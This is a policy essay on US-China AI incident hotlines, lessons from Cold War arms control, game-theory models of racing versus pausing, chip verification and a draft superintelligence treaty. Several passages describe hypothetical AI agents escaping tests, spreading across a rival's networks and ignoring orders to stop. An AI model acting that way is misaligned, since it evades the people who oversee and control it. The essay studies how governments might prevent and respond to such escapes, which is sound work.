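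The next day Bessent went further. He claimed on the television channel CNBC that both leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Press reports trace this agreement only to Bessent's remarks, and neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The Army's planned ECHOTRIBBLE agents might break the agreement, depending on whether disabling a railway's computers counts as a "major" action.

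| Meeting | In both governments' written accounts | In one government's account, or only spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | White House: both sides will say "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No known joint commitment on AI | Xi: AI always under human control. Bessent: no autonomous AI in major military actions |

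### What the channel still lacks

Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. The term might cover any model that breaks out of a test and into a company's servers, or only one that reaches the other country. It is also unclear whether the channel covers military systems, which are the most likely to cause a crisis.

Neither government has publicly accepted a duty to warn the other. The September texts create a channel, and Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings, not that either must. "Prompt" could mean an hour or a week. In his November remarks, he gave no start date and didn't explain how officials would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Nobody has said who will staff the line or what the country receiving a warning should do. In a Bulletin of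 the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria, a technical fault could still look like an attack.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes part of this problem to how governments are organised. It warns that the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process" without agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds, and coordinate economic and security agencies, and that have the authority to act. The most visible American official in these talks runs the Treasury, which doesn't operate cyber agents and may not know when one has escaped.

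Each government could promise to call the other within six hours of learning that one of its agents was acting on the other's networks and had ignored an order to stop. A government that was attacked could ask whether the agent belonged to the other side and expect an answer within a day. The secret register of agents proposed in the previous section would make that deadline realistic. The harder problem is that a government may have sent the agent to spy. To report that it had lost control of the agent, it would have to admit that the agent was on the other side's network, so governments will probably want to report only the escapes they can't hide.

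### What the Cold War agreements did

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington needed about half a day to receive and decode one of the Soviet leader's most important messages. The two governments set up a hotline the following year. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, which gave leaders time to think and reduced translation mistakes. Operators sent test messages every hour.

The hotline had its first serious use during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. On June 8, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and a US aircraft carrier sent planes to help. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the planes were only going to investigate, so that Soviet commanders wouldn't think the United States was joining the war. On June 10, the Soviet premier used it to threaten military action if Israel didn't stop fighting. An AI incident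 channel would also have to let states explain actions that a rival might misread, though they could use it to make threats too.

In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The country that owned the weapon also had to make every effort to disarm or destroy it. Each country had to report if its warning radars detected unidentified objects or signs of interference, and either could ask the other for information. The agreement set no deadline in hours and left each government to judge whether an incident created a risk of war.

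The agreement's effect is hard to judge because there were few accidents of the kind it covered. In October 1986 an explosion and fire crippled K-219, a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles, near Bermuda. Moscow told Washington within about a day and said there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. But the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was due to meet President Ronald Reagan a week later, so he had reasons besides the agreement to be frank.

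The Soviet government had behaved very differently in April, when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl. The 1971 agreement didn't cover power stations, and the government said nothing in public for almost three days, until after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. By September, governments had negotiated a convention that requires states to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. Governments can therefore agree on a reporting rule within months, but in this case they did so only after a disaster.

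The American and Soviet navies made the Incidents at Sea agreement in 1972, after their warships had shadowed each other so aggressively that some collided. They agreed not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, to use agreed signals and to keep their distance. They also met every year to review incidents, usually talking as one group of sailors to another. In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. However, the agreement couldn't prevent deliberate clashes. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the two countries disagreed about the right to sail there.

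A similar code for AI agents could be more useful than a hotline, because it would apply before anything went wrong. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* describes proposals to bar AI from nuclear systems and to require human control over cyberattacks with serious consequences. Breaches would be harder to detect than at sea, where a navy can see that a ship has come too close, because a government may never learn that an agent has entered its networks. Annual meetings would still let specialists compare the cases that both sides knew about.

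### When nobody answers

The United States and China have had a defence hotline since 2008. In 2021, Kurt Campbell, the White House's senior official for Asia, complained that it had "rung in an empty room" for hours. On February 4, 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, and the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and its defence ministry later said that the United States had failed to create the proper atmosphere for dialogue.

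The refusal probably had more to do with policy than with technology. Chinese officials have long suspected that crisis hotlines encourage the United States to sail and fly closer to China by making close encounters less dangerous. Leaving the United States unsure whether China will answer preserves some of the danger and so discourages American patrols. Officials in Beijing may also be unwilling to speak before the leadership has agreed on a position, which can take longer than an AI agent needs to spread.

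This reasoning applies less to a runaway AI, because China gains nothing by refusing a message that explains how to protect its railways. The greater risk is that the agent's owner never calls, for the same reasons the Soviet Union hid the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. Technical staff who talk every week would also be more likely to answer than a defence minister whom the other side calls only in a crisis. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes a similar case for talking regularly.

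### Teaching a rival to be careful

Sharing safety techniques could prevent an escape, while a warning limits the harm after one. Each government has a selfish reason to share them with its rivals, and Danzig recommended helping opponents keep control of their systems.

The United States did something like this with nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s it began to fit them with coded locks, called permissive action links. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described these precautions in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy them. He explained the principle but not the design. The Soviet Union later fitted locks to its weapons, though nobody can say how much the American example influenced them.

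Later attempts show that sharing more than the principle is hard. In the 1990s American officials turned down Chinese scientists who wanted help with such locks, because the details might have revealed too much about American weapons. After 2001 the United States spent nearly $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear arsenal but didn't hand over the locks, the *New York Times* reported in 2007. Pakistani officials also feared that American equipment might contain a secret "kill switch". China would have the same worry about American safety software, particularly while American strategists recommend sabotaging Chinese AI projects. Published methods that Chinese engineers can implement themselves avoid this problem.

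The main objection is that AI safety techniques can also improve performance, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. A training method that makes an agent follow orders reliably also makes it more useful, so armed forces might field it sooner or give it more authority. Stafford and colleagues found the same effect in their model, where a modest safety improvement could raise the overall risk.

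Sharing safety techniques with a rival could backfire if the rival responds by deploying many more AI agents. Suppose that each Chinese deployment has a 2% chance of ending in an accidental release, and that China makes 20 independent deployments. The chance of at least one release is 33%. If American techniques halve the risk per deployment and China responds with 30 deployments, the chance falls to 26%. It returns to 33% only if China doubles its deployments to 40. Even if sharing reduces the risk of an accident, the United States might object to facing 30 Chinese agents instead of 20.

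Sharing some safety techniques is less likely to speed up a rival's AI development than sharing others. A description of how an agent escaped, or a rule that halts all testing after an unexplained connection to the internet, helps a rival guard against escapes without improving its agents. Tests are somewhat riskier to share because a developer could train its model to pass them, and a test of hacking ability could help train a model to hack better. Methods that make an agent more obedient are the most likely to speed the rival up. But researchers already publish many of those methods, so withholding the rest might protect only a small lead. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has suggested starting with limited exchanges that reveal no sensitive details, though he warns that distrust could hinder even those.

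### Wider efforts

Warnings shared only between the United States and China would not help a third country whose hospitals an agent had reached first. On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Its alerts could still be useful, because a company may recognise its own escaped model before any government does.

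On November 21, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Even strong rules might not cover the most likely accidental releases, because the talks concern weapons that choose and attack targets. The rules probably wouldn't apply to a cyber agent that defends a network, or to a logistics system that people are afraid to switch off.

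## Could rival states agree to hold back, and check that each does?

A hotline helps only after an agent has escaped. Rival states could also agree not to build or use the most dangerous AI until they know how to control it, which would give each time for the testing that the agency in the opening case skipped. Such an agreement would last only if both states did better by keeping it than by breaking it, and each could discover a breach early enough to respond.

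### Two kinds of dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race, even though both would prefer that neither did. In a trust dilemma, a state wants to race only if it expects its rival to race. Two such states can both hold back, since neither would gain by racing alone, but they may also both race out of mistrust.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. People who favour racing usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply that an AI that powerful would also be the most dangerous to lose control of, and that a nuclear-armed rival might go to war to stop it. If so, both states would be far better off if neither raced.

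They illustrate this with payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual order, gives the 2 to the state that holds back. That would make restraint the best choice in every case, so the two entries are probably the wrong way round.)

If a state believes its rival will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 10p if it holds back and 2p + (1 − p) if it races. Holding back is better when p is above 1/9, or about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, p would have to be above 50%. Even quite unreliable inspections can therefore support an agreement if both governments regard a race as very dangerous.

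A government that is fairly confident in its engineers may decide differently. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States is 90% sure it could control a superintelligence. It sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, and considers that outcome as bad as losing control of its own. The United States therefore builds the superintelligence, because building carries a 10% risk and waiting carries a 20% risk. If inspections cut the chance of China building one to below 10%, the United States would wait instead.

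### How bad a disaster has to be

Roussel and colleagues calculate how costly a loss of control must be before pausing is in a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that pauses takes full precautions (s = 1). A state that races has a safety level of s = 0.85, so its AI causes a catastrophe 15% of the time if it wins. The result depends on four other quantities:

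- the capability gap between the leader and the laggard;
- the winner's advantage, W, from 0 to 1;
- technological uncertainty, σ, which determines how far luck can outweigh a lead;
- the cost of losing control, C, measured against a safe win, which is worth 1.

When W = 1, a safe loss is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C.

Suppose a state would win with probability P if both made the same choice. If it races while its rival pauses, its chance of winning rises to

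P ÷ (P + (1 − P) × e^−B), where B = (1 − s) ÷ σ.

When the rivals are equal, each has a 50% chance of winning (P). With σ = 0.1, B is 1.5, and a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance to about 82%.

With W = 1, that race is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C) and pausing alongside the rival is worth 0.5, so pausing is better if C is at least 1.59. If the rival races, a state that pauses has an 18% chance of winning and can still suffer from the rival's accident, so pausing is better only if C is at least 8.86.

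The model has four possible outcomes. Equal rivals both race if C is below 1.59 and both pause if it is above 8.86, whatever each expects the other to do. Between those values, they face a trust dilemma. The fourth outcome, in which only the leader pauses, requires a clear lead. Suppose C is 2 and the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. The leader then does best to pause even if the laggard races. The laggard races because doing so against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

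Two changes make it easier for equal rivals to pause, according to the same formulas:

| Equal rivals | C at which pausing pays if the rival pauses | C at which pausing pays even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Winner's advantage halved (W = 0.5) | 0.29 | 3.93 |
| Uncertainty doubled (σ = 0.2) | 0.76 | 2.16 |

The model probably makes pausing look too attractive. In it, if both states pause, one still wins, safely and without delay, so "pausing" means careful development. A real moratorium could postpone the benefits of AI for decades, and a government that valued them highly would need a higher C to accept it.

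Governments also act on the harm they perceive. Roussel and colleagues think this perceived harm is rising, and cite expert letters, opinion polls and government action since 2023. But President Trump revoked one of their examples, President Biden's order on AI safety. They also quote an opposing view. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that a one-sided moratorium would help China. It pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a path to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

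### Why a promise isn't enough

A state could try to reassure its rival with a promise. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a promise by the United States not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. If China believed this, it would have less to fear from losing the race and so less reason to cut its precautions.

A state's promise to hold back is hard to make credible because AI could change both the state's power and the people in charge. A government that breaks its word today loses some of its reputation, but that may matter little to a government that AI has made far stronger than everyone else. American voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival. Even if today's leaders are sincere, power may change them, or their successors may not be sincere.

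Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is unsure whether AI could bring such dominance, because even partial reassurance may then keep it from starting a war. They also suggest steps that would make an attack difficult or impossible, even if later leaders wanted one.

A promise to pause has the same weakness. The more a state could gain by secretly advancing its AI, the less its rival can rely on that promise.

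### What inspectors could check

Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre. In the worst case, governments could halt production.

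Inspectors would then have to check where the chips are and what they are being used for. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes visits to data centres as an established method and video inspection as a relatively established one. A newer method measures how quickly a chip responds to a signal from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server.

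Checking what chips do is harder, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are still in research and development. These include meters that count a chip's calculations, proofs of which training run produced a model, and off switches built into the hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the traffic between a data centre's computers and the outside world. This would give inspectors raw evidence of how the owner used the chips, without requiring either side to trust a processor the other supplied.

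| Question | Possible checks | Can inspectors do this now? |
|---|---|---|
| Where do new chips go? | Tracking from factory to data centre | Largely, if the manufacturers' governments cooperate |
| Are declared chips where the owner says? | Visits, video, signal delay | Yes for visits and video; signal delay is new |
| What are declared chips doing? | Resident inspectors, power and network measurements, meters on chips | Partly; the least intrusive tools don't exist yet |
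| Are there hidden data centres? | Satellites, sales records, spies, whistleblowers | Only for large sites |
| Is anyone doing banned research? | Interviews, whistleblowers, reviews of training data | Only partly |

Hidden data centres are the weakest point in checking an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten looked at eight proposals and found that they focus more on controlling declared sites than on finding undeclared ones. Epoch AI has located only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it focused on large sites and traced 15.7 million chips to an owner. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

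A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips running at half their maximum speed could perform 10^24 calculations in a little over two days. The draft treaty discussed below would ban new training runs above that size. A state could therefore break the treaty in a building that satellites might overlook, if it could get the chips there unnoticed and keep its staff quiet.

Research is even harder to monitor than data centres because it leaves less physical evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors check training runs on monitored chips for new methods, but this can't stop anyone from developing and using such methods in a secret data centre.

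These checks could reveal that a state was training a new model, but not that its army had given an existing one access to a rival's network. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. States could therefore verify a limit on building more capable AI much more easily than a limit on how they use the AI they already have.

### When openness is a threat

A state must reveal enough for its rival to trust that it is keeping an agreement, but doing so may expose weaknesses that the rival could exploit in a war. In a 2020 article, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that this trade-off is the main reason arms control is so rare. In an AI data centre, an inspector might see military work, trade secrets or a way to steal the model's weights.

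Arms control is hardest for technology that soldiers and civilians use in similar ways and in many places. Katzke and Futerman accept that it is therefore unlikely to work for AI in general. They are more optimistic about arms control for superintelligence, because developing it would need unusually large data centres that are visible from space, and a state could keep its military AI elsewhere.

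That separation is harder to maintain in practice. The Pentagon wants its suppliers' newest commercial models within 30 days of release, so a model that inspectors examined in training could soon be used to plan military operations. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge that checking will become harder if developers learn to spread training over many sites or use fewer chips. Recording traffic would expose less than opening up the computers, so tools for doing this are worth funding before any negotiations begin.

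### How long a state has to respond

If a state can develop AI in secret, its rival may discover too late that it has broken an agreement to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each decide how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China. The firms can keep to the pace of safety research because each knows that the other will race if it sees a breach. But a firm's newest models stay hidden until it deploys them. If safety research moves at half the speed of a racing firm and models stay hidden for six months, a firm that cheats gains a lead equal to three months of racing before its rival notices.

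When the danger is moderate, the firms can therefore sustain restraint only if the delay is short enough. When the danger is low, they can't sustain it however short the delay, and when the danger is high enough, they can sustain it at any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the firms could shorten the delay. Between rival governments, those evaluators would have to report to the other side, which raises Coe and Vaynman's problem again.

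Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how the time to respond changes during a pause. The follower starts six months behind the leader. It advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, which accounts for 81% of its initial progress. If the leader stops, the follower soon has less left to learn and slows down, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. In a simplified version, the catch-up time is the lead multiplied by

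(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u,

where u is the follower's progress from learning divided by its progress from its own research. When u is 3.9, the multiplier is 2.

If both countries pause, the gap between their models stays the same, but their computing power keeps growing. A secret project that starts later in the pause can therefore catch up faster. In Gan's example, the country that is behind needs 12 months to catch up if it starts when the pause begins, 8.6 months if it starts a year later, and 5.7 months if it starts two years later. A later start therefore leaves the leading country less time to detect the project and respond.

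Inspections have to become more intensive as the catch-up time shrinks. In the example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2, and a race 1. If the leader catches the follower cheating in time, both race. The follower therefore gains nothing by cheating if the chance of being caught is at least 32%, since at 32% cheating is worth an average of 3.2 − 0.32 × (3.2 − 1), or about 2.5. But neither country will spend more than 1.5 on inspections, because the agreement is worth only 1.5 more than a race. The cost of inspections reaches this limit when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9 of a planned 36-month pause.

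| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries commit to the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It can't start |
| Follower, still six months behind, has the leader's computing power and learns nothing from it | It can't start |

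Matched safety research helps because it makes keeping the agreement safer and so more valuable. The example stops applying at 31.8 months, because too little of the pause remains after that for a secret project to catch up before the scheduled restart.

Gan applies this test to Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. This five-year pause is much longer than any in the table. To make it last, the two countries would probably also have to limit the growth of their computing power, since that growth shortens the time to respond.

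The dates are not forecasts, because Gan invented the payoffs and inspection costs, and the catch-up time comes from judgements by the AI Futures Project. The calculation also assumes that the leader suffers a serious loss once the follower overtakes its paused models. With the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's own scenario, a leader that discovered cheating would at first rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race. Its threat to restart would then not be credible, so the agreement could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

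A 32% chance of detection is also a low standard for preventing a disaster, since more than two-thirds of secret projects would go undetected. By Gan's formula, catching 90% of them would take six times as much inspection at the start, which neither country in the example would pay for. Still, the general point that a long pause needs inspections that tighten over time seems sound, and it doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

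### When one country holds back alone

Gan also finds that one-sided restraint can raise the risk for the whole world. In the simulation, the chance of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 29% if the leader stops for 12 months and puts the computing power into safety research. But it rises to 97% if the leader instead caps the monthly risk from its own AI, and to 87% under a rule that researchers must use older models.

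Those two rules make the leader's own AI safer, but they slow the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most capable. The follower, which does less safety research, then has time to catch up, leaving the world with two highly dangerous programmes instead of one. The risk therefore depends on when the leader slows down as well as by how much.

Even the 12-month pause appears to succeed only if we assume that the danger ends everywhere once either country completes its programme safely. If the follower's programme continues and stays dangerous, the pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%.

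Restraint by a single company also has a limited effect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing laboratories that take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists. They would take 69 months if one rule bound all three. If only one slows down, the others also slow, but by less than they would under a shared rule. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't limit speed, so in this model it wouldn't slow the race.

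### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains the text of a possible treaty. A 2023 draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had already proposed a moratorium based partly on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The main provisions of the newer draft are:

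1. *Purpose.* No member may develop superintelligence or let anyone in its territory do so. Members must help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop non-members.
2. *Government.* An executive council, at first only the United States and China, sets policy and approves surprise inspections. It acts by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the technical body that runs the system.
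3. *Training.* New training runs above 10^24 calculations are illegal. Those between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free. For further training of existing models, the ban starts at 10^23.
4. *Chips.* Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility. Members also search for existing chips and track new ones.
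5. *Use.* Inspectors initially have continuous physical access to the chips. Devices on the chips could later replace some of the visits.
6. *Research.* Members ban research that would make general AI more capable or make the treaty harder to verify. Narrow uses such as self-driving cars remain legal.
7. *Enforcement.* Members try to settle disputes first, then use diplomacy and economic sanctions. As a last resort they may disrupt a project, which could mean the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.
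8. *Duration.* The restrictions last until researchers have a record of several years of solving alignment problems and broadly agree that their methods work, which could take decades.

The limits are strict even by 2025 standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from that year, took about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train, four times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI.

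The ban on research is perhaps the most controversial clause, but without it the other limits would soon lose their effect. Running at half their maximum speed, 16 unmonitored H100s would need about four years to perform 10^24 calculations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the calculations needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After two years of such progress, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in just over five months. The ban is easier to police than it sounds, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research.

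Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up the American lead, expose secrets to inspectors and grant governments surveillance powers they could abuse. But they argue that a private race to superintelligence could put far more power in even fewer hands. The treaty also has a weakness in its council. If the council's consensus rule covers surprise inspections, either the United States or China could block an inspection of itself.

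Katzke and Futerman doubt that a treaty would need much enforcement, because a state that understood the danger would want to build superintelligence only if it thought others were doing so. That may be true of two cautious governments. But Scher and colleagues want to stop every country, including any that disagrees about the danger, and a treaty can't rely on trust alone to stop those countries.

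Some people at AI companies expect a short pause to be enough because AI could do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be too weak for the hardest problems, and that systems strong enough to solve them may be unsafe to rely on. AI does considerably more research now than when they wrote, which strengthens the case for a shorter pause, but it's still unclear whether people could check the results.

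Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet want such a treaty, and President Trump rejected global AI rules in November 2026, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. A useful first step would be for each side to declare its large data centres and let the other count the chips in them. Both would then learn how well inspections work before giving up anything important.

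However, if states delay, a treaty may need stricter controls. The draft leaves existing models in use because it assumes they are safe enough. Scher and colleagues warn that if developers train an AI that could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, a treaty would also have to control how people run it, which requires more intrusive inspections. METR's review of Anthropic's July models suggests that automated research may not be far off. A treaty that limited only training would still have let the director in the opening case deploy the cyber agent.
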